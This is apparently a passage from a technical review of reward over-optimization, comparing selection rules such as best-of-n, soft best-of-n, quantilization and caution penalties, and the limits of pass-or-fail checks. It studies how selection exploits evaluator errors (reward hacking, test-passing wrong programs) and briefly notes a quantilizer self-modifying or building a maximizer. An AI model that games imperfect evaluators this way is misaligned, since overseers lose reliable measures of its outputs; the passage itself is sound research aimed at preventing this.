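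The formula comes from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. People compare M pairs, which involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt at hand. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the system has no reason to expect it to be better than average. It can therefore do no better than to find the best of about 2pM answers, and the largest of N normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean. The KL budget imposes its own limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together,

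$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

A system can come within a factor of about √2 of this bound when K and M are large. People use their M comparisons to judge every pair among √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking, and the system chooses by that ranking.

The data required therefore grows exponentially with the amount of search, measured in nats. To make use of K nats, a developer needs ln(2pM) to be about K, so M has to grow like $e^K$, and each extra nat multiplies the required comparisons by about 2.7. Measured in samples, the growth is slower, because best-of-n uses only about ln n − 1 nats. By the upper bound, ten times as many samples require about ten times as many comparisons; with the all-pairs scheme, they require a hundred times as many. Doubling the gain in true value requires four times the KL divergence, and so the fourth power of the amount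 of data. If comparisons covering 1,000 relevant answers support a certain gain, twice that gain requires comparisons covering a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, with newer and larger models than Gao and colleagues had. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They then recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M.

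These results make it very unlikely that gains grow in proportion to the amount of data, or even to its square root. They are less decisive about the exact formula. Log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added random errors to the labels. Statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the number of prompts also rose, from 2 in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, and some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts.

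The formula gives the height of the peak but doesn't describe the decline after it. In the proofs, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true value given the comparisons. Searching harder against such an estimate eventually stops raising expected true value but never lowers it. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from trained reward models being worse estimates than their data allows. This makes a KL budget of about log(pM) a rough guide at best, especially since nobody knows p for real prompts.

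### Does test accuracy predict how a reward model holds up?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the better of two test answers the higher score. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is safe at any n, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no other reward model can do better in this setting. Real reward models make errors, and the effect on best-of-n depends on which answers they misrank.

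If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, a reward model's accuracy determines how much of a high score is real. At 75% accuracy, half of it is, as in the previous section's example, and at 90%, about nine tenths is. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derived this relationship in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and compared it with actual reward models. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. They used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the share of the possible gain that best-of-n achieved with that proxy was 0.75.

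That correlation is useful, but proxies with similar accuracy behaved quite differently under heavy selection. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy, and with another it fell for nearly all. Wen and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can miss over-optimization. For example, the rare flaw from the previous section appears in only 0.2% of test pairs, so it can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

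When n is small, a reward model's accuracy on a test of picking good answers predicts its best-of-n performance well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on such a test, which mostly involves picking the one good answer out of four. They then used each model to choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and factual questions. Test scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87. With only 16 samples, however, a rare error in the reward model is unlikely to affect which answer is chosen.

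Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, took the comparison much further. They used several of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench 2 to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers of known correctness per problem. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when the reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time, which is a form of accuracy. At large n, the result depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct for three of the reward models, first on all problems and then on those where more search eventually did harm.

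| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Harmed problems, n = 32 | Harmed problems, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8B | 78.4 | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Skywork V2, 4B | 75.5 | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 RM-RB2, 8B | 72.8 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

Across all problems, the reward models with higher test scores gained more from the extra search. On the problems where accuracy fell, the decline was smallest for the middle-scoring model. Yano and colleagues selected these problems by their results, so some decline was guaranteed, and the set differs between reward models. Even so, with the best of the three models, accuracy on these problems fell by more than two thirds while the overall average was still rising, so an operator watching only the average would have kept adding samples.

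Test accuracy seems to predict best-of-n performance less well when the goal is to satisfy a particular user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models' ranking on the new benchmark had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking under best-of-n. The correlation was 0.09 for two alternative benchmarks.

### What a gold model can't show about human judgment

At 30,000 samples, the winning answer to the riddle about holes and water was that a pothole is a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score, the experiment's own measure of quality, was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge", but most people would call the sponge the right answer.

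This kind of experiment can't detect errors that the proxy shares with the gold model. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 networks for both reward models, and they name the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to people. If both models overrate long answers, selecting for length raises the gold score. Human ratings could then start to fall earlier than the gold curve suggests.

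Gold models are also far more consistent than people. Gao and colleagues' gold model always prefers the answer it scores higher, however small the difference, while human raters disagree with each other and with themselves. Aouad and colleagues imitated this disagreement by making labels random when two gold scores were close. This changed about a third of the labels, and the peak gain still grew in much the same way. But random disagreement tends to average out over many comparisons, unlike a bias that most raters share. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

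Problems with known answers don't need a gold model, and results on them confirm that the decline is real. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reported it a year before Gao and colleagues. A 6-billion-parameter evaluator chose among a model's solutions to each problem. The share of problems solved rose up to 400 solutions per problem, with most of the gain coming by 100, and then began to fall, presumably because a larger search turned up more wrong solutions that the evaluator rated highly.

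A researcher found the same rise and fall in an informal experiment with small models. He trained a classifier to recognize mathematical reasoning that leads to correct answers, and used it to pick the best of n attempts. He then made the scoring adversarial by subtracting a small multiple of a stronger evaluator's score from the classifier's, so that the worse attempt won whenever two were nearly tied. Correctness fell substantially before the winners' scores from the original classifier dropped noticeably. This is closer to the adversarial case that Gao and colleagues left out, although the researcher built the adversarial pressure into the scoring formula and no model was trying to deceive anyone.

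Correctness is easy to define in mathematics but much harder to define for advice or explanation, where reward models are most needed. In those areas, Gao and colleagues point to another source of over-optimization that their design can't capture, the gap between what raters choose and what they actually want. Suppose raters comparing answers about two medicines tend to prefer the more confident one. A gold model trained on their choices will also score confident answers higher, so when search finds a confident wrong answer, the experiment records a gain in true value.

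## Selection rules that stay reliable as the number of samples grows

Best-of-n has only one setting, n. Raising it makes the batch more likely to contain a good answer, but it also strengthens selection on an imperfect score. Several other selection rules let an operator draw more samples without strengthening that selection.

### What limits best-of-n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with a benchmark, which can be any better way of answering the same question. The loss is the benchmark's average true value minus that of best-of-n, and it depends on two quantities.

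The *coverage coefficient*, C, measures how rarely the base model produces the benchmark's answers. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the benchmark to its probability under the base model, averaged over the benchmark's answers. If the base model is right 10% of the time and the benchmark returns only those right answers, each is 10 times as likely under the benchmark, so C = 10. The other quantity, ε, is the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the base model's ordinary outputs.

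If true values and scores lie between 0 and 1, and n is somewhat larger than C, then up to a constant factor

$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term is the risk that the batch contains no answer as good as the benchmark's, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from evaluator error. Best-of-n multiplies any output's probability by at most n, so it can raise the mean squared error from ε² to at most nε², which is a root-mean-square error of ε√n. The worst case occurs when the errors are concentrated in a few rare outputs, as in the earlier rare-flaw example. An evaluator that is exact except on one output in 100, which it overrates by one point, has an ε of only 0.1.

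Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any n above a small constant, best-of-n loses at least about ε√n on some problems with a small C, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore unavoidable in the worst case.

The two terms balance when n is about

$$\left(\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}$$

With C = 10, this gives about 40 samples for ε = 0.1 and about 280 for ε = 0.01, again up to constants. Reducing the error tenfold therefore allows only about seven times as many samples. With the constants set to 1, the bound on the loss is 1.2 for ε = 0.1 and 0.33 for ε = 0.01. The first bound is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

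Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3). No selection rule can guarantee a loss below about ¼√C·ε, but this lower bound shrinks faster, in proportion to ε. The difference is large for small errors. For example, when ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε.

Best-of-n does better when no single answer is much rarer than the average suggests. If the probability ratio never exceeds C for any answer, the first term becomes $e^{-n/C}$, and the best n is about C ln(1/ε), or 23 and 46 samples in the two cases above. Best-of-n then comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit that applies to any selection rule. This result covers the base model that is right 10% of the time, and more generally problems whose answers are simply right or wrong. But an operator rarely knows C or ε for a given question, so they can't calculate how many samples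 it will take for the decline to begin.

### Accepting answers in proportion to their excess score

*InferenceTimePessimism*, the rule that Huang and colleagues propose, has a second setting, β, that controls how cautiously the system selects. With scores between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw n answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average excess score equals β. An answer's excess is its score minus t, or zero if it scores below t.
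3. Go through a set of answers in random order, accepting each with probability (s − t)/(1 − t), where s is its score. Return the first one accepted.

If the system accepts none of the answers, it returns an ordinary draw from the base model. In the experiments, the researchers used the same answers for steps 2 and 3 and fell back on best-of-n rather than a base-model draw.

Suppose ten answers score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and β is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.5, because the four answers above it exceed it by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which averages 0.1 over all ten. The system accepts the top answer with probability 0.8 and the next three with probability 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In a long stream of answers with these scores, it would return one scoring 0.9 about 40% of the time. Doubling β lowers the threshold to about 0.32, and the system would then return an answer scoring 0.9 29% of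 the time. With β = 0.01, only the top answer scores above the threshold, so the rule picks the same answer as best-of-10.

The guarantee doesn't worsen with n because β limits how much more likely any output can become. As n grows, the threshold settles at a value that depends only on β and the base model's scores. The rule then multiplies an output's probability by (s − t)/β, which is at most 5 in the example. A flawed answer that the base model writes once in 1,000 samples can't appear more often than once in 200 responses, however many samples the system draws. More samples only make the threshold more accurate and raise the chance that the system accepts one.

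Once n is large enough, the loss is at most about

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \beta C + \varepsilon^2/\beta$$

β should be small enough for the rule to use accurate scores, but large enough to limit the harm from inaccurate ones. The best choice, β = ε/√C, reduces the bound to a constant multiple of √C·ε, which is the limit for any rule. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, with constants set to 1, the bound is about 0.09, compared with 0.33 for best-of-n. Reaching it takes roughly 1/β samples, or about 300 here, times a logarithmic factor. The guarantee only sets a minimum accuracy, so accuracy that starts above that minimum can still fall toward it as n grows.

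The rule is equivalent to maximizing the proxy score minus a penalty on *χ² divergence*, which rises with the square of the probability ratio. A KL penalty penalizes large ratios less. Huang and colleagues point out that selecting under a KL penalty can fail to achieve the same guarantee at any β, and that simulating it can take $e^{1/\beta}$ samples, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

They tested the rule on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, using 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model for the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

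| Base model | Small reward model, best-of-n | Small reward model, new rule | Large reward model, best-of-n | Large reward model, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the small reward model, best-of-n was worse than no selection for every base model, and the new rule turned each loss into a small gain. With the large reward model, best-of-n beat the new rule every time, though only the Mistral difference is clearly larger than the noise. On one problem the researchers examined closely, the large reward model scored the best right answers above every wrong one. In that situation, favoring high scores less strongly can only lower accuracy.

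The comparison favors the new rule in one respect, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β for each combination but ran best-of-n at a fixed 8,192 samples. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n performed about as well. They attribute this to the tasks having right-or-wrong answers, and expect a larger advantage for the new rule when graders also judge the reasoning, but leave that test to future work.

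### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where s is the answer's score. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, a λ of 5 gives the answers probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. At λ = 0 they are equally likely, and at λ = 50 the top answer is picked 99% of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how to set λ, or n in ordinary best-of-n, to the point where the true value peaks.

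In their simplest example, an answer's proxy score is its rank u between 0 and 1, and its true value is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled to a maximum of 1. Their formula for best-of-n gives an average true value that rises from 0.19 for one sample to 0.68 for 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 for 80. Soft best-of-n with a suitable λ avoids most of that decline.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true values. The true values can come from a stronger model or a more expensive reward model, and the operator collects them only once. The method converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection no longer changes the expected true value. For best-of-n, it solves

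$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

where Q(u) is again the average true value at rank u. The left side is the derivative of V(n), the winner's expected true value.

Khalaf and colleagues argue that this search is easy because, under their conditions, the true value either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Their theorem is too broad as stated, since it covers best-of-n with any bounded true value. Suppose the true value is 1 for answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-20 then averages 0.70, best-of-1,000 averages 0.10, and best-of-100,000 averages nearly 1. The curve turns twice, so a solver could stop at the trough or at the lower of two good settings. The claim holds when Q rises to a single peak and then falls, as in the simple example.

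One experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post, with the proxy's ranking deliberately reversed among the highest-scoring ones. The measure was the chance that the chosen summary's true reward beat a random summary's by at least 10%. From roughly 50 samples onward, tuned soft best-of-n scored about 10% higher on this measure than best-of-n, even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries.

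They also trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters each, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model. They tested each proxy on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt. Where the gold score under best-of-n rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak, but no higher, and stayed near it. In some runs the gold score fell from the first extra sample, and the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

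With λ fixed, soft best-of-n also limits how much more likely an output can become, and this limit doesn't depend on n. If the scores are ranks between 0 and 1 and λ is above about 3, then as n grows the rule makes no output more than about λ times as likely as under the base model. Choosing λ still requires some measurement of true value, and a λ fitted to one set of questions may be wrong for another.

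### Penalizing scores that seem unreliable

The rules so far discount all high scores in the same way. If the system could identify which scores were unreliable, it could discount only those.

In 2023, researchers tried to do this with *ensembles*, which combine the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If four reward models have independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores cuts the variance of those errors to a quarter, but any error that all four share remains. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported a benefit, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that same year that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that developers usually train only one reward model per domain because of the cost.

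That paper's own method, called *caution*, needs only one reward model. A second, smaller network learns to predict the reward model's internal features from the text of an answer. It trains on the base model's answers to ordinary questions, so it should predict well for familiar answers and badly for unusual ones. The system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards prediction error to encourage an agent to explore.

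The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B as the base model and the small reward model that had failed in Huang and colleagues' tests. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell shows the highest accuracy reached at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
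|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy and removed most of the decline after it. The text describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, but the table shows a 1.5-point drop from the peak. On the other two benchmarks, selecting the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. The penalty seems useful there mainly as a replacement for a bad reward model, and accuracy on BigBench-Hard still declined by 7.5 points when the two were combined.

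Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first.

The predictor needs to be accurate, but only up to a point. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they could also predict the features of unusual answers. The choice of features also matters. When the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's features, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the main design in the same test.

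*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes Huang and colleagues' rule as too conservative because it holds back equally from all unusual answers, including good ones. The paper's own guarantee depends on a stronger assumption about where the evaluator goes wrong. Its proof uses a simplified linear model in which the evaluator is exactly right about the features that determine true value, and all its errors come from other features. But a fluent wrong answer about two medicines might look entirely familiar, and caution would then leave its inflated score almost unchanged.

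### Quantilization

*Quantilization* is an older proposal that avoids the question of which scores to trust. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented it at a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests basing that distribution on how likely a person would be to take each action. A language model's outputs can also serve as the base distribution. In that case, the system draws many answers, keeps the top 10% and returns one of them at random.

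Picking from the top fraction q of a base distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. If each action does some hidden amount of harm, zero or more, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01, and it holds even if the operator doesn't know what the harms are. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit achieves a higher expected score.

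The limit can still permit a lot of harm. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, one candidate in 1,000 had a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −5. With a very large number of samples, quantilization gives these averages:

| Top fraction q | Chance of a flawed choice | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
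| 0.002 | 50% | 7.4 | −1.3 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

For a fixed q, these results don't get worse as the system draws more samples, whereas best-of-n eventually returns the flaw every time. But an operator who sees only the proxy score has an incentive to keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this objection, warning that performance seems to improve as q is lowered, until it fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from.

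A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but this limit weakens over repeated decisions. Six choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times as likely. If the harm comes from the sequence, the limit on each choice offers little protection. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

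How the proxy errs also matters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when there is a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate true value. Without such a limit, an ordinary action might have a large hidden cost and an equally large hidden benefit. Selecting on the proxy could then keep the cost and lose the benefit, so in the worst case only imitating the base distribution is safe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a more favorable case, in which an agent observes the reward of every state, some of them wrongly, and settles in a random state among those with high observed rewards. Its long-run loss is close to zero when few states have corrupted rewards.

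Carey trained quantilizers on the highest-scoring human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. They did better on all three than agents trained to maximize the proxy. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than plain imitation of all of them on a hopping-robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a driving task and in video pinball. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey notes that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, so it can perform below the guaranteed level.

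Another concern is that an agent satisfied with a good-enough result might build a maximizer to achieve it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if building one is very unlikely under the base distribution, but *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no particular reason to remain a quantilizer when it modifies itself.

### What each rule needs and gives up

| Rule | What the operator must supply | What the rule gives up | Where protection fails |
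|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | β, ideally set from C and ε | Some of the gain from an accurate evaluator | Large errors on ordinary outputs, which make the guaranteed level itself poor |
| Soft best-of-n | λ, fitted to outputs of known true value | Gains at the very top of a reliable ranking | Questions unlike those used for fitting |
| Ensemble | Several reward models | Computation, and good answers on which the models disagree | Errors that the reward models share |
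| Caution | Typical outputs and a penalty weight | Good answers that look unusual | Overrated answers that look familiar |
| Quantilization | A trusted base distribution and q | The difference between the best action and a typical one in the top fraction | Harm from sequences of choices, or a proxy that underestimates without limit |

Suppose again that a flaw occurs once in 1,000 outputs and gets the highest proxy score. With unlimited samples, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 returns it 5% of the time, and soft best-of-n with λ = 20 on ranked scores returns it about 2% of the time. These rates don't depend on what the flaw looks like, but under caution the rate does. A large enough penalty excludes the flaw almost entirely, but if the penalty is too small, caution returns the flaw almost every time.

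All of these rules still require some knowledge of true value. An operator who fits λ or q to 500 judged outputs has a 61% chance of seeing no example of this flaw. The fitted setting would then make selection stronger than is safe. A conservative setting protects against flaws the operator hasn't seen, but it gives up real gains when the evaluator is accurate, as it did for Mistral on GSM8K.

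## Repeated sampling against pass-or-fail checks

Some tasks come with a check that accepts or rejects a candidate. A programmer can run a test suite, and a mathematician can substitute a proposed solution back into the equation. The natural way to search is to keep sampling until a candidate passes. The check doesn't rank candidates, so drawing more samples doesn't favor increasingly overrated ones, as it can in best-of-n. But if the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, more sampling can't raise the success rate past a certain limit.

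The ceiling is easy to overlook because researchers often report *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sampled candidate is correct. (This is unrelated to the coverage coefficient in the previous section.) In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analyzed up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Coverage reached 98%, but choosing the most common answer solved only about 43% of the problems.

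### Where the ceiling comes from

A check can err in two ways. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives an example of each: unit tests can miss edge cases, and checkers for math benchmarks often recognize only some of the valid answers. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, τ the chance that the check accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A wrong answer that passes is a *false positive*. Each sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system draws N samples and returns one of the accepted ones at random, Iyengar shows that it returns a correct answer with probability

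$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

The factor in parentheses is the chance that the check accepts at least one sample. The fraction a/s is the check's *precision*, the chance that an accepted sample is correct. Drawing more samples increases only the chance of an acceptance, so the product cannot exceed a/s. Returning the first accepted sample gives the same result, because the samples arrive in random order.

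The table uses a check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| N | Coverage, 30% of samples right | Success, 30% of samples right | Coverage, 1% of samples right | Success, 1% of samples right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 63% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 79% | 100% | 8.3% |

On the harder problem, 1,000 samples contain about 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. The check accepts 9 of the right answers and 99 of the wrong ones, so only 9 of the 108 accepted answers are right. The check works tolerably on the easier problem but is nearly useless here, because there are so many more wrong answers for it to accept by mistake.

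Writing the ceiling as

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{f}{\tau}}$$

shows how good a check has to be. To reach 50% on the harder problem, the operator must cut false positives from 10% of wrong answers to 0.9%. Reaching 90% requires about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, f has to be well below p, so a search for rarer answers needs a stricter check.

Small experiments may not reveal these effects. Iyengar proves that the success rate with N samples is at most Nf lower than it would be if the check accepted no wrong answers. With f = 0.1%, a trial with 10 samples loses at most one percentage point to false positives, even on a problem where unlimited sampling would mostly return wrong answers.

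The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it with an average success rate can give the wrong coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage, but the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. False positives also vary across problems. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. The formula also assumes that samples for a given problem are independent, and Iyengar notes that duplicate or near-duplicate answers could make it inaccurate, especially at large N.

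### Weaker models with unlimited samples

A developer might hope to match an expensive model by drawing many answers from a cheap one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Other researchers had added many hidden tests to both benchmarks, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and the extended tests as the truth, so a false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

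For each model, the paper estimates the accuracy of the programs that passed the original tests, which is the accuracy that unlimited sampling would reach. This accuracy was lower for weaker models, with a roughly linear relationship across model families. For many of them, even unlimited sampling against those tests would not match the accuracy of a single program from GPT-4o, the strongest model tested.

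One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A weak model wrote a function that also rounded every number down to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the function passed, but it failed the hidden tests, which included decimals. Other false positives mishandled empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones. The false positives also scored worse than the correct programs on all four measures of readability, such as following a requested naming convention.

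Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks analyzed and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. The extended tests may also miss some bugs, which would make the true ceilings even lower, but the weakest models' ceilings are uncertain because these models produced no passing program for some tasks. The models are now old, and the comparisons between specific models matter less than the condition under which repeated sampling fails. A weak model can't catch up through sampling if its passing answers are less accurate than a strong model's first attempt.

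### When a wrong answer costs something

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice, a program with a hidden bug may be much worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a reward of 1, a false positive a penalty, and a failure to find a passing program a 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on tries was five or fewer, even with free computation, for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

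With such a penalty, every accepted answer to a given problem has the same expected value, whether it arrives on the first try or the hundredth. The operator should keep sampling until an answer passes if that value is positive, and shouldn't start if it is negative. A limit in between, such as three tries, makes sense only because problems differ and the operator doesn't know which ones are hard.

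Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of repeated sampling, with parameters measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. One rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, because programs for easy tasks usually pass on the first try. As a result, 16% of programs accepted on the first try are wrong, compared with 42% of those accepted on the second.

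If the penalty for a false positive equals the gain from a correct program, the expected reward per task is 0.45 with one try, 0.47 with two and 0.46 with three. With no limit on tries, it falls to 0.43, which is worse than trying once. If the penalty is twice the gain, one try is best, and if it is ten times the gain, it is better not to use the model. These figures depend heavily on the model and the tests. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives became more common only slowly as the number of tries grew, so when the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

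### Which model's errors pass more often?

Iyengar's evidence seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models get wrong programs past the tests more often. Using programs from 17 models on HumanEval, he measured how often the original tests accepted a wrong program. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with the models' accuracy was 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP.

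Both results can be true because they concern different conditional probabilities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the chance that an answer is wrong given that it passed, P(wrong | pass). Iyengar measured the chance that an answer passes given that it is wrong, P(pass | wrong), which is f in the formula. Both papers use the phrase "false positive rate", and Iyengar presents his result as a replication. To see how the two probabilities are related, suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every right answer.

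| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt (assumed) | 10% | 90% |
| P(pass given wrong), as measured for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o | 1.5% | 31% |
| P(wrong given pass) | 12% | 3% |

A wrong program from the strong model is about 20 times as likely to pass as one from the weak model, but the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, so its passing programs are more reliable. The example also reproduces the limit on weaker models, since even with unlimited samples the weak model reaches only 88%, below the strong model's 90% on a single attempt.

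A likely reason P(pass | wrong) rises is that a capable model makes subtler mistakes. Its wrong programs handle ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones, while many of a weak model's wrong programs don't work at all. A developer who upgrades the base model therefore can't assume that the old test suite will catch as large a share of wrong programs as before. This matters most on hard problems, where even the new model is usually wrong.

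Learned evaluators show a similar effect, but it is easier to correct. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers to math problems more often from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the smaller 8B version. Iyengar then reset the passing score for each base model so that 90% of its right answers passed. After that, only 9 of the 19 reward models still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about half, as expected by chance. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. A test suite has no passing score to adjust, so the only remedy is to write more tests.

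### Asking more judges

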